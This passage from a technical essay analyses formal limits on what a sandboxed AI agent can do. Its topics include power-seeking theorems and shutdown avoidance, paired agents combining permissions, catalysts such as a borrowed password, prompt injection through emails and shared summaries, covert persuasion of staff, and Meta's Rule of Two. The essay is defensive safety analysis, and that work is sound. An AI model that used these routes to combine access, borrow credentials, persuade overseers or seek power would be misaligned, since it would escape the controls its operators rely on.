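Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment that involves no rewards. It treats the agent's next n actions as the input to a channel and the state of the world afterwards as the output. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the largest mutual information over all ways of choosing the actions:

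Eₙ(s) = max I(next n actions; state after n steps).

If actions have no random effects, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can produce in n steps. The invoice agent can produce at most 4²⁰ different states with a day's labels, so its empowerment over the day is at most 40 bits.

Removing actions cannot raise empowerment, because any way of choosing among the remaining actions was already available. Taking a permitted action can raise it, however. One-step empowerment is zero in the corridor, where the agent has only one action, and rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, in the hall, where it can choose among three rooms. Using the highest value over all reachable states fixes this problem, with the same drawbacks as for POWER. Empowerment also shares POWER's weakness in the end-state example, since it is zero when only the wiped accounts remain.

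The result also depends on what counts as the later state. One example is the clerk who follows the label or does the opposite, depending on a hidden coin. The agent's empowerment is zero if the later state includes only whether the clerk pays, but 1 bit if it also includes the coin. A designer who leaves the coin out of the description would therefore miss the control an agent has when it can see the coin.

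Turner and colleagues report that POWER agrees with intuition in some cases where empowerment does not. They also mention experiments in two-player games, where agents that minimized the human player's empowerment behaved like adversaries and agents that maximized it were helpful.

Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed attainable utility preservation, a penalty to discourage side effects. The designer picks some auxiliary goals. The penalty for an action is the total amount by which it raises or lowers the agent's ability to achieve each goal, compared with doing nothing.

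Removing a permission can increase this penalty. Suppose the auxiliary goal is to have the archive intact at the end of the day. The agent can delete the archive, but it can also restore it from a backup that works nine times out of ten. Deleting the archive lowers the best chance of having it intact from 1 to 0.9, a penalty of 0.1. If the company removes the permission to restore, the penalty for the same deletion rises to 1. Permitted actions can also increase the penalty, for example if the agent uses up the only backup before deleting the archive.

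A penalty influences what an agent prefers to do but doesn't stop it from doing anything. A gate could turn the penalty into a limit by giving the agent a fixed allowance and refusing any action whose penalty exceeds what is left. The remaining allowance would then be a monotone, because nothing refills it. The gate would have to calculate the penalties correctly, and the allowance would cover only the auxiliary goals that someone had listed.

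### A model of agents that gather resources

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) comes closest to the language of resource theories. It models a world made up of separate regions. At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions, and what it can do in a region depends on what it has allocated there. Its action changes the region's state and determines which resources come back. These, plus any resources the agent held in reserve, are what it has for the next step. The agent assigns a value to each region's final state and follows the plan with the highest total value.

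A plan for one region is a "cheap lunch" if no step loses resources and at least one step gains some. The main theorem concerns a region whose state the agent doesn't care about. Suppose a cheap lunch there yields resources that let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, and that the cheap lunch and the plan for elsewhere don't compete for the same resources. Then every optimal plan takes resources from that region. The same is true for an agent that does care about the region, if the gain elsewhere exceeds the most that the region's state could matter to it.

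In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's example, the Bit Universe, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or use one unit to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it values. Suppose it starts without energy, a region it doesn't value holds three bits, and a region it values holds four 0s. It can burn all three bits in the neglected region and flip three 0s. Alternatively, it can burn two of those bits and one of the 0s, then flip the other three 0s. Both plans produce three 1s. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal plan destroys all or all but one of the neglected region's bits whenever the other regions hold at least as many 0s as the neglected region has bits.

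A monotone proves that no plan can produce more than three 1s in this case. Let M be the agent's energy plus the number of unburned bits in both regions. Burning a bit leaves M unchanged and flipping one lowers it by 1. M starts at 7. To finish with f valued 1s, the agent must flip at least f times, so M ends at 7 − f or less. But those f bits are still unburned, so M is also at least f. Therefore f ≤ 7 − f, so f is at most 3.

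This proof doesn't use the agent's values. Benson-Tilsen and Soares need those values to predict what the agent will do, whereas a resource theory bounds what it could do. Both approaches assume the agent has unlimited computation, which makes an upper bound cautious but weakens a prediction, since a real agent might never find the best plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge this weakness and add that their agent stands outside the world it acts on, which makes it awkward to model the agent's own destruction or improvement.

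Both approaches also let the agent leave resources unused, so extra resources never hurt. They differ over resources that come from nothing. The model allows a "free lunch", which yields resources without requiring any. In a resource theory, anything the agent can make from nothing is free, so a designer would have to assume the agent already has it.

For a sandbox, the theorem suggests blocking every action that would gain resources from a protected region, so that no optimal plan can take anything from it. But this rule would still allow actions that do damage without gaining resources, such as deleting an archive.

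### The debate over the power-seeking theorems

A bound that covers every policy holds whether or not the agent seeks power. The power-seeking theorems instead concern how likely an agent is to try to exceed its limits, and critics dispute how far they apply to real systems.

The original theorems assume optimal policies, but trained agents are rarely optimal. Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with a weaker property, retargetability. A decision rule takes some setting, such as a reward function, and gives the probability of each outcome. The rule is retargetable from outcomes A to outcomes B if a single reshuffle turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. Then, among all the reshuffled versions of any setting, at least as many favour B as favour A. If n different reshuffles work and never produce the same setting twice, at least n times as many favour B as favour A.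 A rule that always chooses A is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it.

Turner and Tadepalli's main example is Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores rooms and collects items. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm, never leaves the first room, so no change to the rewards can make it fetch something from elsewhere. An algorithm that explores three more rooms can find a sword, and swapping the sword's reward with that of a key in the first room changes where it goes. They speculate that better learning algorithms will generally be more retargetable.

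It also matters whether the agent is retargetable over moves or over final outcomes. If only one of five opening moves keeps the player alive, a rule that is retargetable over moves will usually choose one of the four fatal ones, while a rule that is retargetable over final outcomes will usually survive.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts that learned policies tend to seek power to the extent that they optimize the reward function used in training. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes Turner's argument that trained policies generally do not optimize reward. By its account, power-seeking has been proved or measured only for optimal policies under symmetric rewards, for learned goals under certain assumptions about training, and in small simulated worlds. In its view, whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as undesirable is an open empirical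 question.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to counting reshuffled goals at all. Someone who helps an old lady across the street would rob her if we swapped the values they place on helping and robbing, but it doesn't follow that they could easily have become a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list multiplies the reshuffles that favour crime without making crime much more likely. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to choose good reward functions, so not every reshuffle is equally likely, but reply that it may be hard to specify one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking. The count is then a starting point for someone with no other information, and the two sides disagree about how much training changes it.

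Thorstad's "Dreamland" is a different objection. It replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, that the agent can move around in but never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Thorstad argues that if this conclusion is right, adding such a network is an easy way to make agents safe. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would treat all those states much like shutdown, but that reply gives up the counting argument.

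Dreamland is also a problem for POWER as a safety measure. With 99 such states, independent uniform rewards and no discounting, the average best value inside Dreamland is 0.99, compared with 1/2 for ordinary shutdown, yet the agent can affect the outside world no more than before. The POWER score depends on how finely the designer divides up the states. Splitting a harmless state into many harmless ones does not change the greatest chance of a protected outcome.

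Thorstad also argues that even a proof that agents avoid shutdown would not show that they will disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that keeping options open leads to accumulating resources at others' expense.

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* tests the idea with an agent whose desires are random. These desires can concern anything about how the world turns out, including the choices the agent makes on the way. Such an agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two one-off options. Gallow finds biases towards options that leave less to chance, towards options that allow more choices later and, in many decisions, towards keeping its present desires. There is no general bias towards survival or resources.

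A game of Russian roulette shows that a bias toward having more choices can work against survival. In each round the agent can end the game safely or play with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. An agent with random desires will probably play, because playing can lead to many further choices. Gallow adds that two of the biases conflict for plans to gain power, because there are more such plans but their results are less predictable. Gallow does not know which effect is stronger.

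In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin asks what it is to promote a goal. Arguments that certain means promote most goals need an answer to this question first.

### Power as a set of options

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a limited version of the claim. In its model, an agent faces a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. Each strategy gives a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome. Position t gives at least as much power as position u if every lottery available at u is also available at t.

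Tarsney assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility and whose utility function is randomly generated without favouring any outcome in advance. Such an agent is more likely to choose option t over option u if t offers all of u's lotteries and some others. If t extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose t. Survival usually gives more power in this sense, at least if a living agent could, by doing nothing, produce the same lottery that would result from its death.

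But this order leaves many positions incomparable, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking can predict the choices of such agents. Suppose there are four outcomes. Position t lets the agent rule out one outcome and makes the other three equally likely. Position u lets the agent raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each.

| Agent | Best expected utility at t | Best expected utility at u |
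|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Without knowing which kind of agent is more common, nobody can say which position an unknown agent will probably choose.

The set of lotteries available to an agent is a better safety measure than POWER. Removing actions cannot add lotteries to the set. The agent's own choices cannot add any either, because the agent could already obtain any lottery available after a choice by planning to make that choice. Only luck can enlarge the set, for example when the agent guesses a code correctly.

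Tarsney's proof also leads to a complete set of monotones, the best expected utility available for each utility function. The available lotteries form a convex set, so a flat surface can separate it from any lottery outside, as in the proof about channels by McIver and colleagues. Therefore t offers every lottery available at u exactly when, for every utility function, the best expected utility at t is at least as high as at u. POWER averages values of this kind, so it does not show whether a particular goal is within reach. The greatest chance of a protected outcome is the best value for the goal of causing that outcome.

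Tarsney considers another measure, which averages the agent's greatest chance of bringing about an event over all possible events, where an event is any set of outcomes. In the end-state example, this average falls from 7/8 to 1/2 when only one end state remains, again regardless of which one.

Near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, would tempt agents with most goals. Tarsney therefore expects the theorems to predict more about agents that have a good chance of attaining it than about agents in a world with many competing powers. One agent's power does not always reduce another's. For example, if several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings.

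| Measure | What it bounds | For whom | If someone removes permissions | If the agent takes permitted actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POWER | Average best discounted value over many goals | An agent with unknown goals | Cannot rise | Can rise |
| Highest POWER over reachable states | The most POWER the agent could ever have | An agent with unknown goals | Cannot rise | Cannot rise |
| Empowerment | How many bits about later states the agent can determine | An agent that fixes its next n actions in advance | Cannot rise | Can rise |
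| Attainable utility penalty | Nothing, unless a gate enforces an allowance | An agent that tries to avoid the penalty | Can rise | Can rise |
| Energy plus unburned bits | How many bits the agent can flip | Any agent in the Bit Universe | Does not change | Cannot rise |
| Set of available lotteries | Best expected value for every goal | Any agent | Cannot grow | Can grow only by luck |
| Greatest chance of a protected outcome | The probability of that outcome | Any agent | Cannot rise | Cannot rise on average |

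## Other agents, catalysts and people

The maximum probability of a protected outcome depends on one agent's permissions and on a model of everything around it. In practice, other agents work beside it, it may borrow tools, and people read what it writes. Each of these can invalidate a limit proved for the agent alone.

### Safe alone, unsafe together

Suppose the company adds a second agent to keep the supplier register up to date. This agent can add and change accounts but cannot label invoices, so it can't move any money on its own. The invoice agent on its own can move up to €20,000 a day, but only to accounts the company has listed. Together they can pay anyone. The register agent adds a stranger's account, the invoice agent approves an invoice from the stranger, and the clerk pays it. The agents don't have to plan this or even exchange a message, because a fraudster can achieve the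 same result by getting hidden instructions to both of them.

The invoice agent's limit on where the money goes fails here, because it relied on nobody changing the register, which the register agent can do. The limit on the amount still holds, because editing the register doesn't change the certificate M, which is the money paid plus €1,000 for each approval left. The pair can therefore still move at most €20,000 a day. In general, a certificate for one agent also covers a group if no member can perform an operation that raises it. The proof is the same as for a single agent, with everyone's permissions in one list.

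*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a general model of such combinations. It starts from a system's abilities, such as searching for flights or reading a database. (Spera calls these abilities "capabilities", a word that in security refers to a kind of reference.) It then adds rules of the form S → T, meaning that a system with every ability in the set S also gets every ability in T. Some rules can describe what people do for the system, such as the clerk's payments.

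The closure of a starting set A, written cl(A), is everything the rules eventually yield. We compute it by starting with A, adding the results of every rule whose requirements are all present, and repeating until nothing new appears. A computer can do this in time proportional to the size of the rule list. The designer chooses a set of forbidden abilities, and A is safe if cl(A) contains none of them.

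Spera's main theorem is that two safe sets can form an unsafe one. The proof needs only three abilities. Let u be "edit the register", v "approve an invoice" and f "pay any account", where f is forbidden and the only rule is {u, v} → {f}. Then

cl({u}) = {u}, cl({v}) = {v}, cl({u, v}) = {u, v, f}.

{u} and {v} are each safe, but {u, v} is not. Checking agents one at a time therefore cannot prove that a group is safe. Spera acknowledges that logicians and security researchers have known of such failures for decades, and presents the result as a formal statement of the problem for AI agents built from many tools.

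### Finding the dangerous combinations

Removing abilities from a safe set leaves it safe. Every unsafe set therefore contains a minimal unsafe set, one that becomes safe if it loses any one member. In the example, {u, v} is such a set. Spera suggests listing the minimal unsafe sets once and checking every new group of agents against the list.

The list of minimal unsafe sets can be very long. If a breach takes 20 steps and either of two abilities is enough for each step, there are at least 2²⁰ such sets, or about a million. Even finding the smallest one can be hard, because if some abilities serve several steps, we have to choose the fewest abilities that cover every step. This is a standard NP-hard problem, and nobody knows a fast general method for solving it.

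Spera claims that deciding whether a given set is a minimal unsafe set is computationally hard (coNP-complete). This can't be right unless P = NP, because a computer can decide it by computing the closure of the full set and then the closure with each member left out in turn. For a set of ten abilities, that takes eleven quick computations.

A company that knows which agents it runs doesn't need the list. It can pool their abilities and compute a single closure, which assumes that all the agents cooperate. Writing down all the rules is harder. For example, if nobody has noticed that the clerk relies on the register, the closure will not contain f.

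Spera also claims to prove that new abilities bring diminishing returns. The gain from adding a set B to A is |cl(A ∪ B)| − |cl(A)|, the number of abilities that B adds to the closure. Spera's theorem is that this gain is submodular, meaning that an ability adds no more to a large set than to a small one. But Spera's own three-ability example contradicts this. Starting from nothing, adding u or v alone gives a gain of 1, while adding both gives 3. Diminishing returns would allow at most 2. The proof relies on a result about rank functions that doesn't hold for the size of a closure.

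The error matters because Spera uses the theorem to justify a shortcut, in which repeatedly adding the ability with the largest immediate gain is supposed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible total. Suppose that u and v together unlock 100 further abilities, while two other abilities, w and x, each unlock one. With room for two additions, the shortcut picks w and x for a total gain of 4, although u and v would gain 102. An auditor who ranks permissions by what each unlocks alone would put u and v, the most dangerous pair, last.

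Joint requirements are common in ordinary work. Spera analysed 900 sequences of tool use from two public benchmarks and found at least one joint requirement in 42.6% of them (47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench). A program identified the requirements in ToolBench. Two people who labelled a tenth of those sequences by hand largely agreed with each other, but Spera notes that the program could still overcount or undercount. Most joint requirements are presumably harmless, as in Spera's example of a travel system that needs both a price and a visa check before it can book a flight.

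### Useless channels that work together

In quantum physics, even a capacity of zero can be misleading. A channel's quantum capacity is the number of quantum bits it can carry reliably per use. Smith and Yard (2008), in *Quantum Communication With Zero-Capacity Channels*, found two channels that each have zero quantum capacity but have a joint capacity above 0.01.

One of them is an erasure channel, which delivers its input half the time and otherwise reports a loss. Lost inputs go into the surroundings, so the surroundings get as much as the receiver does. If the receiver could reconstruct the data, so could someone who collected the lost inputs. That would produce two copies of the data, and quantum mechanics does not allow copying.

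The other channel is too noisy for quantum data but can carry ordinary messages in secret. *For quantum information, two wrongs can make a right* (2010) adds that the channel's users can verify this secrecy, which makes it good enough for practical cryptography. Smith and Yard show that the channel carries more than 0.02 secret bits per use, and that combining it with the erasure channel gives a quantum capacity of at least half its secret-bit rate. In their account, each channel overcomes the problem that stops the other from carrying quantum data alone.

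They knew of no such effect in ordinary communication, where the capacities of two channels used side by side add up, but that rule assumes the channels' noise is independent. The encrypted text and the key of a one-time pad each reveal nothing about the message on their own, but together they reveal all of it. Agents' effects can combine in the same way. If a hidden coin determines whether the clerk follows each label or does the opposite, an agent that sees the coin and another that sends the labels can together decide every payment, though neither can alone. Two sandboxes that share a secret or a source of randomness therefore need to be analyzed together.

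### When limits add up

Groups are easy to analyse if every rule has a single requirement. Each new ability then traces back through a chain of rules to one starting ability, which belongs to one agent or another. So

cl(A ∪ B) = cl(A) ∪ cl(B),

and a group of safe agents is safe.

For resources that are quantities, if the monotone is additive, the agents' combined limit is the sum of their separate limits. Two invoice agents with 20 approvals each can cause at most €40,000 of payments a day. If they share one pool of 20 approvals, the limit is €20,000 however they divide them, because handing over an approval doesn't change the total. Someone still has to check any operation that uses resources from both agents, because a monotone that never increases under each agent's own operations may increase under a joint one.

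The risks from separate agents can also add up. Suppose g₁ is a certificate for the harm one agent could cause, g₂ is one for the harm another could cause, and neither agent's operations raise the other's certificate. Then g₁ + g₂ never rises on average and is a certificate for the pair. If each agent has a daily risk of at most 0.02, the pair has a daily risk of at most 0.04. With 50 such agents, the bound reaches 1 and is useless.

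The bits that agents can send also add up. Two invoice agents can together send 80 bits a day, so a random 60-bit code that is long enough to stop one of them gives no protection if the guarded operation accepts input from both.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a practical rule for keeping dangerous combinations apart. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse hidden instructions, Meta wants each agent to have at most two of these properties in a session:

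- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

In Spera's terms, {A, B, C} is a minimal unsafe set. An agent that needs all three must either start a new session with a fresh context or work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions.

In Meta's example, an email assistant reads a spam message with instructions to collect the user's private mail and forward it to the attacker. The attack fails if the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, has no private mail to collect, or can write only to trusted recipients. The invoice agent has all three risky properties, because it reads strangers' invoices (A), can open the key folder (B) and causes payments (C). Removing its access to the folder would remove B, unless we count the bank account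 behind the clerk as a sensitive system.

An agent may swap one property for another during a session if this breaks the chain of attack. For example, it could browse the internet first, then permanently give up communication before opening internal systems.

The rule applies to one agent at a time, so two agents that each obey it can break it together. Suppose one agent reads strangers' emails and private files, and writes summaries to a shared folder. A second agent has access to private data, reads the summaries and sends emails. Instructions hidden in a stranger's email can pass through a summary to the second agent, which can act on them. To prevent this, the company has to treat the summaries as untrustworthy input, as a system of tags would.

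The rule also assumes that the harm begins with an outsider. An agent trying to damage the company's systems on its own would need only B and C. Meta accepts that the rule does not cover agents' own mistakes or excessive privileges.

### Catalysts

A limit can also fail because of something the agent uses and then gives back. Suppose the invoice agent borrows the accountant's password, adds an account to the register and returns the password. An evening check of what the agent holds will find nothing new, but the register has changed. Resource theorists call something used in this way, like the password, a catalyst.

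Catalysts can also help in less obvious ways. In *Entanglement-assisted local manipulation of pure quantum states*, Jonathan and Plenio consider Alice and Bob, who are again limited to their own laboratories and a telephone. They share a state with the list (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) and want one with the list (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0). By Nielsen's theorem, they can be certain of success only if the target's list majorizes the starting one. It doesn't, because the two largest entries add up to 0.75 in the target's list and 0.8 in the starting one. Their best chance of success is 80%.

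In Jonathan and Plenio's example, a banker now lends them another entangled pair, with the list (0.6, 0.4). Each entry of the combined list is the product of one entry from each list, such as 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

| Largest entries added | Start | Target | Start with catalyst | Target with catalyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
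| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5 | – | – | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 6 | – | – | 0.92 | 1 |
| 7 | – | – | 0.96 | 1 |
| 8 | – | – | 1 | 1 |

With the catalyst, the target's sum is at least as high in every row, so the conversion is certain to succeed and Scrooge gets the catalyst back unchanged. The critical sum rises from 0.75 to 0.80 because the target's four largest products now come from three of its entries instead of two.

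The same numbers give an example in the reverse direction, with a ball hidden under one of four cups. No reshuffling of the cups turns the probabilities (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0) into (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1). A coin that is 60% likely to show heads makes this change possible, and the coin ends with the same odds and independent of the ball.

A designer can't easily anticipate every catalyst. Jonathan and Plenio knew of no general way to find one and searched by computer, but they proved that a maximally entangled state never works as a catalyst. Son found that most catalysts must closely match the starting state. In a broad class of resource theories, a catalyst that works for every starting state makes nothing new possible.

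Son also shows that even a worthless object can act as a catalyst when the rules stop an agent from carrying memory between steps, because the object can serve as that memory. A blank shared file might do this for an agent if the sandbox keeps wiping its memory.

### Monotones that hold with any catalyst

To be safe against catalysts, we need monotones for which M(s) ≥ M(t) whenever s + c → t + c for some catalyst c. Additive monotones, of the kind that Fong and Nava-Kopp study, have this property. The conversion implies that

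M(s) + M(c) ≥ M(t) + M(c),

and if M(c) is finite it cancels. The certificate for the invoice agent's money works this way. If the agent borrows five approvals and has to return five, it can't have spent them.

Monotones that take a maximum don't have this property. Suppose M is the value of the most valuable account that an agent's passwords can open. The conversion then implies only that

max(M(s), M(c)) ≥ max(M(t), M(c)).

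If the borrowed password opens a very valuable account, both sides equal M(c) and we learn nothing about s and t.

Jonathan and Plenio show that, with any catalyst, a conversion can be certain only if the largest entry does not fall and the smallest does not rise. The largest entry of a combined list is the product of the two lists' largest entries, so the catalyst's contribution cancels when the combined lists before and after the conversion are compared. The same is true of the smallest entry.

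These conditions are weaker than Nielsen's. For lists of four entries, they cover his conditions for k = 1 and k = 3 but not k = 2. In Scrooge's example, the largest entry rises from 0.4 to 0.5 and the smallest falls from 0.1 to 0, so the conditions correctly allow a conversion that is impossible without help. A designer who uses only such conditions can prove fewer things impossible.

A catalyst may make a conversion more likely even when no catalyst can make it certain. Nielsen's incomparable pair, (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), is an example. No catalyst can guarantee converting the first into the second, because the largest entry would fall. The best chance is 80% without a catalyst and about 90% with the catalyst (0.65, 0.35). (Jonathan and Plenio print the two states in the opposite order, but their formula gives these figures for this direction.) The best chance of converting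 the second into the first is 50%, and no catalyst can improve it.

The catalyst must return to exactly its original state. Son reports that allowing it to change by even a tiny amount makes almost any conversion possible, an effect physicists call embezzlement. For example, if an agent borrows a shared pool of a million approvals and returns it 20 short, the pool has shrunk by only 0.002%, but the 20 missing approvals are enough to pay out €20,000.

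### How much can a message change?

An agent that can write to people has authority over whatever they might do in response. The counting bound depends on the chance that the best fixed message causes the protected outcome. We can calculate this chance for a lock with a random code, but for a human reader we have to estimate it from experiments.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

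| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control | Additional shift achieved by AI |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of these debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

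The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to similar lengths and delays, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted how persuasive a conversation was, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

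In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. Most of the effects faded. After five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on new donations.

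These people had agreed to a conversation about a set topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when an AI has to wait for an opportunity to persuade. They recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot they had built. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned the participants to three groups for eight weeks. One group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

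The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion would shift the result by about 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation by about 21.

Velez and colleagues distinguish between receiving a message and accepting it. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. Those who did encounter it changed their views little. Users with more opportunities to have conversations about basic income had more than twice as many of them, but their views changed no more. A covert conversation typically contained 54 words about basic income, compared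 with 212 in the open one. Users also rated the covert chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

### From average effects to a bound

Neither study measures the probability used in the counting bound. Both report averages over many people, and changing one's mind about a policy is different from breaking a payment rule. A bound must hold for the most willing employee, the best moment and the most effective message, because an agent could look for all of these. It is therefore little reassurance that covert persuasion failed on average if an agent is free to argue openly.

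Small chances also add up. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has a 1% chance of persuading any one employee to add an account to the register. If it can try 100 employees and their decisions are independent, it succeeds with probability 63%. At 21% per person, ten employees are enough for a probability of about 90%. The counting bound stops being useful even sooner. If the best fixed message has a 1% chance of success, the bound reaches 1 once the agent can choose among 100 messages.

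The experiments suggest some useful restrictions. A sandbox can limit how much and how fast the agent writes, although the slowed-down AI kept about 70% of its effect. The sandbox can also control whom the agent contacts and which subjects it may raise. Velez and colleagues suggest that auditors could detect covert persuasion by comparing a chatbot's answers to the same questions over time. The invoice agent is restricted much more tightly, because its labels could spell out only about eight letters a day, and only to a clerk who knew the code.

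### Restricting people's responses

A company can also restrict what people are able to do in response to an agent. Suppose the payment program rejects everything except approved invoices of up to €1,000 from listed suppliers. The clerk then can't exceed these limits, however persuasive the agent is. The proof treats the clerk as another agent, adds the clerk's permissions to the list of permissions and covers everything the clerk might choose to do, so nobody has to estimate how easy the clerk is to persuade.

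For more dangerous actions, the company can require approval from two people. If an agent had a 21% chance of persuading each person, and the two outcomes were independent, it would persuade both 4.4% of the time. But an argument that convinces one person is more likely to convince the other, so the real figure could be much closer to 21%.

These restrictions make people less useful. A clerk who can't make exceptions can't pay a new supplier in an emergency. The loss is greater when the AI's purpose is to advise. A hospital that consults an AI about a diagnosis wants the doctor to be free to act on the answer. If the doctor could choose only from a short list of harmless treatments, the bound would be tighter but the advice would be less useful.

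Approval by a person has its own drawbacks. Meta mentions extra friction for users, people who confirm warnings without thinking, and background tasks where asking someone is "disruptive or ineffective". An approval step protects the company only if the person approving would refuse a bad request.

Restrictions on people are also harder to enforce. The payment program can control what the clerk does on screen, but it can't stop the clerk from phoning the accountant to ask for a change to the register. Complete mediation would have to cover such calls, which a company can discourage with rules and training but can't block entirely. Someone must also be able to change the payment program. If the agent's messages can reach that person, directly or through colleagues, the limit depends on their judgement. The company could keep the agent's messages away from its administrators, but they would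 then have to decide what to allow the agent without hearing its reasons.
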